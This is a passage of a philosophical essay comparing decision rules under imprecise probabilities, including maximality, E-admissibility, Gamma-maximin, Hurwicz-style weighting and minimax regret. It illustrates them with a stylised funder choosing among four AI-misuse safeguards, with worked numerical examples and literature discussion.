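In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that in many such cases the two things are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Mozart is more creative than some very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from that sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no such small improvement could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must also be comparable. If neither is better and they are not equal, some other relation must hold between them.

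In the four-safeguard example, a small improvement can make two comparable safeguards incomparable, which Chang thinks is impossible. Suppose a weak version of weight security averts only 4 units if the attacker copies the weights. At p = 0.3 it averts 2.8 units in expectation and classifiers avert 3. Higher values of p favour classifiers even more, so classifiers are better on every distribution. If the 4 is raised to 4.3, weight security averts 3.01 units at p = 0.3, and classifiers are no longer better on every distribution. One could still call the pair on a par, but the credal set gives no reason to prefer that description to "incomparable", and the funder's options are the same under either.

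John Broome's *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) suggests another reading, on which "better than" may be a vague term, like "bald". The claim that someone is bald can be neither true nor false, and so may the claim that one option is better than another. Maximality closely resembles supervaluationism, the usual logic for vague terms, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the term precise. But Mogensen does not interpret the rule this way. On his interpretation, "classifiers are better than weight security" is false, because it does not hold on every plausible distribution. On the supervaluationist interpretation, it is neither true nor false, while "one of the two is better, or they are equal" is true, since it holds at each value of p.

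Philosophers developed parity and vagueness mainly for values that are hard to weigh against each other, such as those of two careers. In the example, the values are exact and only the probability is uncertain, so it matters what the credal set represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi distinguishes between a person who has a definite opinion but cannot identify it and a person whose opinion is itself indeterminate. If the funder is the first kind of person, her opinion is one value of p between 0.3 and 0.7, and given that value, either one safeguard is better or they tie. If her evidence does not support any one value, she cannot find one by introspection. Evidence as thin as that on AI safeguards usually puts people in the second position, which is more naturally described as incompleteness. Vagueness better describes the separate problem of where exactly the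 credal set ends.

### Does a wide credal set permit almost anything?

A rule that ranks one safeguard above another only if it is better on every probability in the set gives less guidance as the set grows. If p could be anything from 0 to 1 and screening were unavailable, the rule would not rule out identity checks, because they are better than classifiers when p is below 1/7. Mogensen argues that for people who care about all the consequences of their actions, the set is nearly always wide enough to limit the rule's guidance.

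Mogensen compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets and, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates, saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Anyone who wants to do as much good as possible seems bound to give to the second, but saving a life also has effects that continue indefinitely. Studies conflict on whether bed nets make the future population larger or smaller. A larger population would strain the environment more but would probably also produce more inventions. Either effect might slightly change the risk of human extinction, and by one calculation he cites, lowering that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

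So almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects, about which we know hardly anything. Mogensen concludes that at least one plausible probability distribution favours Make-A-Wish. If so, maximality permits either donation. He thinks direct efforts to reduce extinction risk are in no better position, since nobody can observe whether they achieve their distant aims.

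He cannot prove that the credal set must be so wide, and appeals to intuition instead. He claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out. He is also inclined to believe that the usual ranking of the charities is correct, although he does not know how to defend it.

Suppose that each safeguard has side effects beyond the next attack, such as changing how fast developers release new models, and that for any pair these effects could favour either safeguard by up to d units in expectation, whatever p is. Without side effects, classifiers beat identity checks by at least 1.1 units, so they keep their lead only if d is below 1.1. Screening keeps its lead over identity checks only if d is below 1.4. At d = 1.5, none of the four safeguards can be ruled out, even though 1.5 units is small compared with the 10 that classifiers avert in the case they are built for.

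This seems to be the right result when the question is which safeguard does more good overall. If unknown side effects could cancel the whole advantage of classifiers, the funder does not know that classifiers do more good overall, and she lacks the information needed to rank them first. She can still ask a narrower question. She may have good grounds for saying that classifiers avert more harm from the next attempt than identity checks do, but none for saying that they make the world better over the next thousand years. Mogensen's argument is powerful against the second kind of claim but does not affect the first, provided that she does not present one as the other.

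Uncertainty makes the safeguards harder to compare only if it is about how they differ. If all four would delay new models by the same unknown amount, that delay adds the same quantity to each expectation and cancels out of the differences between them. In that case d is zero, however uncertain the funder is about the delay.

### Do only the ends of the set count?

Suppose that new evidence narrows the range for p to between 0.45 and 0.65. Classifiers are better than weight security when p is above 0.5, which covers most of this interval, and their advantage runs from –1 to 3. Yet under maximality neither is better, just as when the range was 0.3 to 0.7. The verdict would also be the same if the credal set contained just two distributions, with p = 0.45 and p = 0.65. A critic can object that the rule takes no account of anything between the endpoints, including the evidence that p is probably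 above 0.5. The rule may even encourage motivated reasoning, because anyone who wants to avoid ruling out a favourite option need only find one plausible distribution on which it is better.

Part of this complaint is about credal sets. "Probably on the high side" weights some members of the set more heavily than others, and a credal set has no weights. In the forum discussion *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant thinks that a forecaster who gives a range from 10 to 40 percent should either have combined the analysis into a single figure or have said under what conditions each end applies. Another replies that this is an argument against imprecise credences, not against maximality. The reply is fair, because someone who has grounds for weighting the members should use the weights, and will often end up with a narrower set or a single number.

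We also can't rank the safeguards by how much of the interval favours each one, because that share depends on the scale, as it did for ice in clouds. Classifiers are better on 75 percent of the range for p, but on 83 percent of the range for the odds of the service route, p/(1 – p), and on 68 percent of the range for the odds of the copied-weights route.

The ends of the range hold more information than the complaint implies. New evidence multiplies the odds of the service route by the ratio of the evidence's likelihood on that route to its likelihood on the copied-weights route. Starting from a range of 0.45 to 0.65, classifiers become better on every distribution if the evidence is more than 1.22 times as likely on the service route. Weight security becomes better on every distribution if the evidence is more than 1.86 times as likely on the copied-weights route. With the original range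 of 0.3 to 0.7, the factor is 2.33 in both directions. So under maximality, a set that leans towards the service route doesn't produce a preference today, but the funder would need less further evidence to prefer classifiers than to prefer weight security.

The objection is harder to answer when only a tiny part of the set dissents. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a case where every plausible distribution but one favours an option by a very large margin, and the exception slightly favours the alternative. Maximality then gives no preference between them. Trivial evidence that rules out the exception creates a strict preference, while much stronger evidence that affects only the other distributions changes nothing. The essay adds that the ends of a credal set are usually vague, so the verdict may depend on an arbitrary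 choice of where to put them.

The four-safeguard example includes such a case. Weight security is better than identity checks by 5.1 units at p = 0.3, and it stays better until p reaches 9/13, or about 0.692. Above that, up to 0.7, identity checks are better, by at most 0.1 units. If these were the only two safeguards, maximality would permit the funder to buy identity checks. If she had set the upper limit at 0.69 instead of 0.70, it would not, even though no evidence about AI misuse could justify choosing one limit over the other.

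A commenter on the essay defends the rule by arguing that each distribution in the set is one admissible way of representing limited information. None of them is therefore an outlier, and a disagreement between any two means that the information does not favour either option. This argument is persuasive if it is clear which distributions belong in the set. The essay's author replies that if people can tell plausible distributions from implausible ones, they can presumably also tell more plausible ones from less plausible ones. The author seems to be right about the boundary in the example, since the funder who wrote down 0.7 would hardly have claimed to see a difference in kind between 0.695 and 0.705.

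The essay therefore proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. Its simplest version applies when neither option is better on every distribution. It takes the midpoint of each option's range, subtracts one from the other, and divides by the sum of the two half-widths. For weight security against identity checks, this is

(5 – 2.5) / (2 + 0.6) ≈ 0.96,

on a scale where 1 is fully better. For classifiers against weight security it is 0. These figures match most people's first reaction to the two comparisons. In the example, however, each expectation is a straight line in p, so the midpoint of its range is simply its value at p = 0.5. The direction of each graded verdict is the one that a funder would get by assuming p = 0.5 from the start, and the evidence did not support that assumption.

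With more than two states, adding the same background prospect to both options can reverse the midpoint rule's choice between them, as the essay acknowledges with an example. Options A and B have expected values of (1, –1, –1, –1) and (0, 0, 0, –2) on the four extreme distributions of a set. A's range is –1 to 1 and B's is –2 to 0, so the rule favours A. If a background prospect worth (–1, –1, 1, 1) is added to both, A's range becomes –2 to 0 and B's becomes –1 to 1, so the rule favours B. The essay does not firmly endorse this version, but suggests that the reversal may be defensible because the ranges of total value have changed. A funder would find that hard to accept, because the effects of a safeguard already in place could reverse her choice between two new ones, even though those effects are the same whichever she buys. Maximality does not allow this, because it depends only on the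 difference between the options, and anything common to both cancels out.

The funder can keep maximality and still meet the objection about slivers by checking where each difference changes sign. The ranking of classifiers and weight security reverses at p = 0.5, in the middle of the credal set, so they would remain incomparable under any reasonable change to the set's bounds. The ranking of weight security and identity checks reverses at 0.692, so close to the edge of the set that "incomparable" depends on the second decimal place of a bound that nobody measured. There she can fairly say that weight security is better unless p is above 0.69, and leave anyone who favours identity checks to argue that p is that high.

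## Which safeguards would be best on at least one plausible distribution?

Maximality permits the funder to buy supplier screening, although at every plausible value of p some other safeguard averts more expected harm. E-admissibility does not, because it keeps an option only if that option has the highest expected value on at least one plausible distribution (the E stands for "expectation"). Levi (1974) introduced the rule in *On indeterminate probabilities*. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) defended it by analogy with belief, arguing that choosing an option that is best on none of the probabilities one still regards as permissible is like judging a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible, and that nobody should do either.

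He adds that even an orthodox Bayesian has to agree about cases like screening. Suppose the funder thinks she has one exact opinion about p but cannot work out what it is. She still knows that screening is not the best safeguard under that opinion, because screening is not the best under any value the opinion could take.

### One distribution against every rival

Formally, option f is E-admissible if there is a plausible distribution p such that, for every available option g,

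E(f) under p ≥ E(g) under p.

Maximality is a weaker requirement than E-admissibility, because f only has to do at least as well as each rival on some distribution, which can differ from rival to rival. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrate the difference with the example of a politician who consults a committee of experts. Under maximality, she may choose an option if, for each rival, some expert thinks the option is at least as good. E-admissibility requires a single expert who thinks it is at least as good as every rival.

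Screening does at least as well as classifiers when p is 0.45 or lower, and at least as well as weight security when p is 0.55 or higher. Each condition holds for some p between 0.3 and 0.7, so neither classifiers nor weight security is better than screening at every plausible p. But no p meets both conditions, because either classifiers or weight security always averts at least 5 units, and screening averts 4.5. Maximality therefore permits three safeguards, including screening, while E-admissibility permits only classifiers and weight security.

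Pairwise comparisons cannot show this, because they establish only that screening is sometimes better than classifiers and sometimes better than weight security. That would also be true if screening averted 5.5 units instead of 4.5, so maximality permits screening in both cases. But at 5.5 units, screening would be the best safeguard for every p between 0.45 and 0.55, so E-admissibility would keep it.

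Levi makes this point with two versions of a bet. In the first, one gamble gains $55 in one state and loses $45 in the other, a second gamble does the reverse, and the third option is to decline both. The probability of each state could be anything from 0 to 1, but at least one gamble always has an expected value of $5 or more, so declining is never best. In the second version, each gamble gains $45 or loses $55. At even odds, both gambles have an expected value of –$5, so declining is best. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, because no option beats any other on every distribution. Levi counts this against maximality, since it ignores the size of the gains and losses, which plainly bears on the choice.

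Every E-admissible option is maximal, as Troffaes proves. If an option is best on some plausible distribution, no rival has a higher expectation there, so no rival can beat it on every distribution. The two rules can therefore disagree only about options that are maximal but not E-admissible. When there are only two options, the rules coincide, because a maximal option does at least as well as its only rival on some plausible distribution, which makes it best there.

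### Checking each option

Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, reduce the test to one linear program per option. A linear program finds the largest value of a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the states. They must satisfy the bounds that define the credal set and give the option an expectation at least as high as that of each rival. The program lets the probabilities add up to any number z up to 1 and makes z as large as possible. The option is E-admissible exactly when z reaches 1, because the unknowns then form a probability distribution that meets every constraint.

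With two states, we can solve the inequalities by hand.

| Safeguard | Best only if | Plausible values of p |
|---|---|---|
| Service classifiers | p ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Weight security | p ≤ 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Supplier screening | p ≤ 0.45 and p ≥ 0.55 | none |
| Identity checks | p ≥ 7/6 | none |

To find which of 40 proposals are best on at least one plausible distribution, a funder would solve 40 optimization problems, one per proposal. Testing for maximality would instead require checking up to 1,560 pairwise differences, although each of the 40 problems has an extra constraint for every rival proposal.

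Troffaes's six bets on a coin, with a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.70, provide a check on all this.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Best when the probability of heads is | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 or more | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/5 or less | keeps | keeps |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2/5 to 2/3 | keeps | keeps |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | never | rejects | rejects |
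| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | never | keeps | rejects |
| 6 | 4.1 | –0.3 | never in this range | rejects | rejects |

Bet 5, like screening, has a fixed return that is never the highest. Checking only the corners of the credal set is not enough, as bet 3 illustrates. Bet 2 is better than bet 3 at 0.28, and bet 1 is better at 0.70, so someone who checked only these two ends would wrongly discard bet 3, which is the best bet in the middle.

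### If the budget can be split

So far the funder has had to put all her money into one safeguard. Suppose instead that she can spend half on classifiers and half on weight security, and that half the money buys half the effect. The expected harm averted is

5p + (5 – 5p) = 5,

whatever p is. The split beats screening by 0.5 units on every plausible distribution, so maximality now rejects screening too.

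The split need not be exactly even. If a share w of the money goes to classifiers, the funder averts 7 − 4w units at p = 0.3 and 3 + 4w at p = 0.7. Both figures exceed 4.5 when w is between 0.375 and 0.625.

Whether half the money buys half the effect matters more. If splitting loses a fraction s of the effect, the even split averts 5(1 – s), which is above 4.5 only if s is less than 10 percent. Weight security could easily lose more than that, because a thief may need only one unprotected route to the weights. But s could also be negative. If the first half of the spending on each safeguard bought 60 percent of its effect, the split would avert 6 units and would be the best option for every p from 0.4 to 0.6. So whether screening stays on the list can depend on how costs and effects scale, which the funder may be able to find out even if she learns nothing more about p.

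A funder who cannot split the money could toss a fair coin and buy classifiers on heads and weight security on tails. Before the toss, this too averts 5 units in expectation at every p, and it avoids the losses from half-finished work. Troffaes uses the same argument against bet 5. Choosing bet 2 with 20 percent probability and bet 3 with 80 percent probability has an expected return of 2.4 on both heads and tails, which is better than the sure 2.35 from bet 5. He concludes that perhaps bet 5 should not count as optimal. This argument cannot rule out an E-admissible option, because on the distribution where that option is best, none of the options in the mixture does better, so their average doesn't either.

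The coin toss is a problem because it leaves the funder with one safeguard, not half of each. If it lands heads, she has classifiers, which are incomparable with screening, and she may wonder why she did not buy screening. The argument works only if she will accept the result, and a public body might find it hard to explain to a legislature why it chose a safeguard by lot. Walley, who favours maximality, thought it reasonable to assume that mixtures are available. Levi thinks they usually aren't, and points out that if every mixture were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options.

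### When the two rules agree

Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility keep the same options if the list includes every mixture of its members and the credal set is closed and convex. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove a more general form of this result in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The important step is that if an option is not best on any distribution in a closed convex set, some mixture of the options that are best on at least one distribution beats it on every distribution in the set. For screening, the even split is such a mixture. The paper also extends the result to open convex sets, which contain none of their boundary, if the options are mixtures of finitely many alternatives.

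It can fail when a convex set contains only part of its boundary. Their counterexample, published in 2003, has three states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and three options. One option pays 0.2 in every state, another pays 1 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, and the third, g, pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in states 1, 2 and 3. The expectation of g is 0.2 + p₂ − 2p₁. The credal set contains the distributions with p₁ at most 1/3 and p₂ below 2p₁, and those with p₂ equal to 2p₁ and p₁ above 0.2.

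Option g is never best. Where p₂ is below 2p₁, it is worth less than the certain 0.2. Where p₂ equals 2p₁, it is worth exactly 0.2, but p₁ is above 0.2 there, so the bet on state 1 is worth more. Yet no mixture of the other two options beats g everywhere. A mixture with any weight on the bet is worth less than 0.2 when p₁ is below 0.2, and on some of those distributions g is worth almost exactly 0.2. The only mixture with no weight on the bet is the certain 0.2, which is worth no more than g where p₂ equals 2p₁. Option g is therefore maximal even when all mixtures are available, but it is not E-admissible.

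Adding the single distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to the set would make g E-admissible, because all three options tie at 0.2 on that distribution. This result is significant for the theory because it means that E-admissibility cannot in general be reduced to pairwise comparisons, even with mixtures. It makes little difference to the funder, since no evidence about AI misuse could show whether one point on the boundary is plausible. She can therefore include the whole boundary, and then the exception does not arise.

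### Should the set include compromises?

The requirement of convexity is harder to dismiss. Suppose the funder has two rival models of how attackers behave, one implying p = 0.3 and the other p = 0.7, and regards nothing in between as plausible. The even split averts 5 units on both models. But weight security averts 7 at p = 0.3 and classifiers avert 7 at p = 0.7, so the split is best on neither model and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits it, even if she can divide the money in any proportion, because no other division does better on both models. She would have to give classifiers less than half the money to avert more than 5 at p = 0.3, and more than half to do so at p = 0.7. The split becomes E-admissible if she also regards p = 0.5 as plausible, because classifiers, weight security and every division between them avert 5 at that value.

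Whether the funder should include 0.5 is part of the general dispute about averages. Schervish and colleagues limit their paper to cases where the values of the outcomes are exact. They consider convexity uncontroversial in those cases but acknowledge that it is disputed elsewhere. Jansen and colleagues also assume convexity but cite philosophers who argue for sets without it. The worry that averaging can make independent events look connected doesn't arise here, because the models disagree about a single event. The funder should probably include 0.5. To leave it out, she would need a reason to reject the view that the models are equally likely to be right, and she has no evidence about how to weight them.

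Even then, the split is only narrowly permitted, because it is best at just one value of p, where it ties. If splitting loses 1 percent of the effect, it averts 4.95 units and is not best at any value of p, so E-admissibility forbids it with or without the compromises. People who hedge between two models usually expect to lose a little of the effect by doing so. E-admissibility permits a hedge only if it would be best under some single opinion about p, and this seems a more serious problem for the rule than the dispute over convexity.

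A choice among three options can show whether someone's credal set includes the compromises between 0.3 and 0.7, but comparisons between pairs of options cannot. The difference between two expectations is linear in p, so an option that beats another at both 0.3 and 0.7 also beats it at every value in between. Now suppose there are three options and the split averts 5.1 units. The split is best only for p between 0.49 and 0.51, so a funder whose set is the whole interval could choose it, but a funder who admits only 0.3 and 0.7 could not.

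*Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2010) generalised this by showing that any two different sets of probabilities, whatever their shape, lead to different E-admissible choices in some decision problem. It also gave axioms that E-admissible choices must satisfy. Under one of them, an option that is inadmissible when mixtures are available is also inadmissible when they are not. Someone who thinks that screening becomes a reasonable purchase when the budget can't be split has to reject that axiom. This work thus identifies what the two sides disagree about, but it does not show that the funder must accept the axiom.

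### Giving up an assured return

Critics of E-admissibility can object that, when the funder can buy only one safeguard, it rules out screening, the only one whose expected benefit does not depend on p. She must then choose between two safeguards, either of which may avert only 3 units. She knows that one of them is better than screening, but not which.

The rule also makes screening's status depend oddly on which other options are available. If the funder can choose only between screening and classifiers, or only between screening and weight security, E-admissibility permits either option. When all three are available, it forbids screening. Maximality never does this, because any option it permits in each of several lists is also permissible in the combined list. Levi accepts the oddity but denies that it is irrational. A funder who buys screening when classifiers are the only alternative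 commits herself only to the view that screening is the better of the two on one permissible opinion. She does not claim that this opinion is correct, so she has no reason to apply it to a longer list.

His reply to the main objection is that no permissible opinion recommends screening. Committees often settle on everyone's second choice, but screening is not second for everyone. Members who think p is 0.3 or 0.7 rank it second, while a member who thinks p is 0.5 ranks it below both classifiers and weight security. If the members agreed on any probability between 0.3 and 0.7, they would no longer want screening. Screening is attractive because its benefit does not depend on p, not because it is a compromise between opinions about p.

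Levi leaves some room for caution. As Schervish and colleagues note, he applies E-admissibility first and only then lets other considerations, such as security against bad outcomes, decide among the remaining options. This does not help in the example, because E-admissibility has already ruled out screening, and classifiers and weight security have the same lower expectation of 3.

The weak point in Levi's defence is the analogy with belief. The funder can buy screening without judging it to be the best safeguard. She can consistently think that one of the others is better, be unable to tell which, and prefer not to risk averting only 3 units. If she can cheaply split the budget between the others, or would abide by a coin toss between them, she can avert 5 units in expectation whatever p is, so avoiding that risk is a poor reason to buy screening. If she can do neither, Levi's case depends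 on the axiom that mixtures she cannot have should still count against screening, and she can reasonably reject that axiom.

How much the rejection should worry her also depends on how narrow it is. Jansen and colleagues propose a rule between maximality and E-admissibility. An option passes if, for each rival, some expert rates it at least as highly as that rival, and the experts used for these comparisons differ by no more than a chosen amount. To pass, screening at 4.5 units needs one expert who puts p at 0.45 or lower and another who puts it at 0.55 or higher, a gap of 0.1 when the whole set spans 0.4. At 4.9 units the gap would be only 0.02, yet E-admissibility would still reject screening. Jansen and colleagues also give an invented example with ten stocks, in which the stock with the highest lower expectation was not E-admissible but passed the intermediate test once the experts' distributions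 could differ by 0.01. They suggest that an investor could reasonably prefer it to both of the E-admissible stocks.

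## What happens if safeguards are ranked by their worst plausible expectation?

Gamma-maximin scores each option by its lower expectation and chooses the one with the highest score. (Gamma is a traditional symbol for the set of distributions, and "maximin" is short for maximising the minimum.) A funder follows this rule when she prefers the certain 4.5 units from screening to a safeguard that might avert only 3. In the four-safeguard example, screening scores 4.5, classifiers and weight security score 3 each, and identity checks score 1.9. If the funder can divide her budget without loss, an even split between classifiers and weight security scores 5 and comes first.

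This rule gives each safeguard a single score, so any two safeguards can be compared. Classifiers and weight security are now tied, and even the smallest improvement to either breaks the tie. If engineers improve the classifiers by 0.3 units on both routes, the classifiers score 3.3 and rank above weight security, although the two are still incomparable under maximality.

Troffaes proves that every option Gamma-maximin chooses is also maximal. On the distribution where a rival does worst, the rival's expected value equals its lower expectation, and the chosen option's expected value is at least as high, so the rival cannot be better on every distribution. But Gamma-maximin can choose an option that is not E-admissible, such as screening or bet 5 in Troffaes's coin example. Bet 5 always returns 2.35, and Gamma-maximin chooses it because its closest rival, bet 3, has an expected return of only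 2.28 if the probability of heads is 0.28.

The conflict with E-admissibility disappears if the budget can be split. Troffaes compares Gamma-maximin to a game against nature, in which nature picks the plausible distribution that is worst for the player. If nature picks p = 0.5, no safeguard or mixture of safeguards averts more than 5 units in expectation, so the lower expectation of any choice is at most 5. The even split has a lower expectation of exactly 5 and is also E-admissible.

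### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known evidence that people avoid unknown probabilities comes from an example Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays 1 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins on | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
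|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III. No single probability distribution supports both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than blue. Preferring IV to III implies that blue or yellow is more likely than red or yellow. Both include yellow, so this implies that blue is more likely than red. Gamma-maximin selects exactly this pair of choices. Maximality permits both these choices and their opposites, because the bets in each pair are incomparable.

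The pattern is weak evidence that the rule is rational. Some experiments suggest that it is less common than economists used to think, and the encyclopedia attributes a rival explanation to Al-Najjar and Weinstein. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet probably has an advantage over you. People who carry this suspicion into the laboratory may avoid bets II and III because they expect the experimenter to have filled the urn against them. They can reason this way using ordinary probabilities.

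### What the axioms assume

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem of 1989 gives the rule a more formal defence. Several of its conditions come from orthodox theory. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, the person must not be indifferent between all options, and an option that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. The other two conditions concern mixtures:

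- *Certainty independence.* Mixing two options in the same proportion with a third option never changes which of the two is preferred, provided that the third has the same value in every state.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If a person is indifferent between two options, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.

A person meets all these conditions exactly when she follows Gamma-maximin with some closed convex set of distributions.

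Orthodox theory has a stronger independence condition, which applies whatever the third option is, and the funder violates it. With the whole budget to spend, she prefers screening to classifiers, by 4.5 to 3. But if half the budget is already committed to weight security, spending the other half on screening averts 7.25 – 5p units in total, which falls to 3.75 at p = 0.7. Spending it on classifiers averts 5 units whatever p is, so she then prefers classifiers. This seems reasonable, because classifiers protect the route that weight security leaves open, and a funder who cannot estimate p has good reason to want both routes covered.

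The theorem is less helpful on whether she should rank the safeguards at all. It assumes completeness, so someone who thinks two safeguards can be incomparable will reject it. It also derives the set of distributions from her preferences, so the set may reflect her caution as well as her evidence. The theorem does not require her to use every distribution her evidence allows.

### Attackers who respond, and harm that lasts

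Attackers choose their route, so the suspicion that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe is reasonable here, though it would be misplaced with an honest experimenter. Suppose an attacker can see which safeguard the funder bought and can then shift p anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. If the funder buys classifiers, the attacker lowers p to 0.3. If she buys weight security, the attacker raises it to 0.7. Either way the funder averts 3 units, which is the Gamma-maximin score. The comparisons under maximality assumed no such reaction. Tossing a coin to choose between the safeguards is no longer worth 5 units, because the attacker can wait for the result. The attacker's ability to react is the best argument for using Gamma-maximin to choose among safeguards, and it applies only as far as attackers can observe the defences and change their plans.

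Another argument for worst-case rules is that some harm is irreversible. The funder might buy classifiers, see how attackers behave and change course if she could correct her mistakes. But if the first serious attempt could do permanent damage, she may never get to use what she learns, so she has more reason to want a tolerable result under every plausible distribution.

Gamma-maximin protects the funder against errors in her probabilities, but a safeguard with a good worst expectation can still have a terrible outcome. Suppose a fifth safeguard is known to avert 10 units half the time and nothing otherwise, whichever route the attacker takes. Its expected value is 5 on every plausible distribution, so Gamma-maximin ranks it above screening, even though it has a 50% chance of failing completely. If complete failure would be a permanent catastrophe, the funder has to give that outcome a much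 larger negative value or set a separate limit on its probability.

### Sensitivity to the lower end of the range

Suppose the funder keeps 0.7 as the upper limit for p but reconsiders the lower limit. If the lower limit is 0.44, classifiers score 4.4 and screening ranks first with 4.5. Raising it to 0.46 gives classifiers a score of 4.6, which puts them first.

Any rule that always picks a single option has to switch at some value of p, and a funder with one exact value of p would switch from weight security to classifiers at 0.5. The more serious problem is that a small part of the range can decide the choice. When p can lie anywhere from 0.44 to 0.7, classifiers avert up to 2.5 units more than screening and never more than 0.1 units less, but gamma-maximin still chooses screening because of the values between 0.44 and 0.45. Maximality permits classifiers with either limit.

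Narrowing the credal set has thus made Gamma-maximin choose an option it had rejected. Troffaes points out that this cannot happen under maximality or E-admissibility. Gamma-maximin also usually chooses a single option even under complete ignorance. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, screening would still come first with 4.5, identity checks would move up to second with 1, and classifiers and weight security would share last place with 0. A reader who saw only that ranking could not tell that the funder knew nothing about p. The rule has further problems when decisions come in sequence, and can even lead someone to refuse free information.

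### Harm averted or harm remaining?

The scores so far measure the harm that each safeguard averts, but the funder could just as well measure the harm that still happens. Suppose that without any new safeguard, an attempt would do 10 units of harm through the hosted service and 20 with copied weights, perhaps because nobody can switch off a stolen copy.

| Safeguard | Harm remaining, hosted service | Harm remaining, copied weights | Expected harm remaining | Worst expectation |
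|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service classifiers | 0 | 20 | 20 – 20p | 14 |
| Weight security | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Supplier screening | 5.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 – 10p | 12.5 |
| Identity checks | 6 | 19 | 19 – 13p | 15.1 |

Weight security now ranks first, although neither the safeguards nor the evidence about p has changed. It still ranks first if the budget can be split, because the even split leaves 12 units at worst.

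The ranking reverses because Gamma-maximin uses each safeguard's own worst distribution, and changing the score changes which distribution is worst. Weight security averts the least harm when p is 0.7, but attempts through the service also do less harm without safeguards, which exactly offsets this weakness. Classifiers and screening leave the most harm at p = 0.3, when an attacker is most likely to have the weights. If unprotected harm were 20 units on both routes, the order would not change, because certainty independence covers amounts that are equal in every state. Here the amounts differ between routes, and weight security ranks above screening once an attack with copied weights would do over 3.75 units more harm than one through the service.

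Maximality and E-admissibility give the same verdicts with either score, because they depend only on the differences between safeguards.

Harm remaining is probably the better score for a worst-case rule, because it is what victims suffer and what an attacker would try to increase. But a funder who uses it needs to know how harmful an unprotected attack would be on each route, which she could ignore under the other two rules. She must also decide what else to include, because any safeguard already in place, and any other loss that depends on the attacker's route, can change which new safeguard ranks first. Forecasters who disagree 200-fold about the level of risk are unlikely to provide reliable figures for all of this.

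### Giving weight to the best case

A less pessimistic rule also takes account of the upper expectation. It extends a proposal that the economist Leonid Hurwicz made in 1951 for cases of complete ignorance. If the worst expectation has weight a, the score of an option is

a × lower expectation + (1 – a) × upper expectation.

With a = 1, this is Gamma-maximin. With a = 0, it is Gamma-maximax, which chooses the option with the highest upper expectation. In Troffaes's coin example, Gamma-maximax selects bet 2 because its expected payoff would be 2.88 if the probability of heads were 0.28.

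For harm averted, classifiers and weight security both score 7 – 4a, while screening scores 4.5 whatever the value of a. Screening therefore wins if a is above 0.625. Below that, the other two tie for first place, and the rule can't separate them. For harm remaining, where the lowest score wins, classifiers score 6 + 8a, weight security scores 10 and screening scores 8.5 + 4a. Classifiers win if a is below 0.5 and weight security wins if it is above, while screening never comes first. The ranking depends on whether the funder counts harm averted or harm remaining, just as it does under Gamma-maximin. The funder must also choose a, which no evidence about attackers can determine because it describes her attitude to uncertainty. She can still use the rule to explain her choice. For instance, if she buys screening because of the harm it averts, she is giving the worst case at least five eighths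 of the weight.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret leads to the same choice whether the funder counts harm averted or harm remaining. An option's regret on a given distribution is the best available option's expected value minus its own, so the unprotected harm cancels out. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. At p = 0.3, the best safeguard averts 7 units and classifiers avert 3, so classifiers have a regret of 4. Weight security has the same regret at p = 0.7. Screening has a regret of 2.5 at both ends of the range, identity checks have a regret of up to 5.1, and an even split has a regret of 2. The choice is therefore screening, or the even split if the funder can divide the budget.

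Minimax regret is also less sensitive to small parts of the range of p. With p between 0.44 and 0.7, the largest regret is 1.2 for classifiers and 2.5 for screening, so the rule chooses classifiers where Gamma-maximin chose screening. Its choice switches when the lower limit falls to 0.375.

A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option the funder rejects can change which one she chooses. Suppose the developer offers to move staff from guarding the weights to monitoring the service, which would avert 16 units of harm on the service route but add 4 on the other. The expected benefit is 20p – 4, or 2 units at p = 0.3 and 10 at p = 0.7. With this option included, the largest regret is 4 for classifiers, 5 for the new measure and 5.5 for screening. The funder turns down the new offer but now buys classifiers instead of screening. Under Gamma-maximin she would still choose screening, because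 each option's score is independent of the other options. She therefore has to defend her list of options if she uses minimax regret, and her choice of what to count if she uses Gamma-maximin.

### Experiments with learning systems

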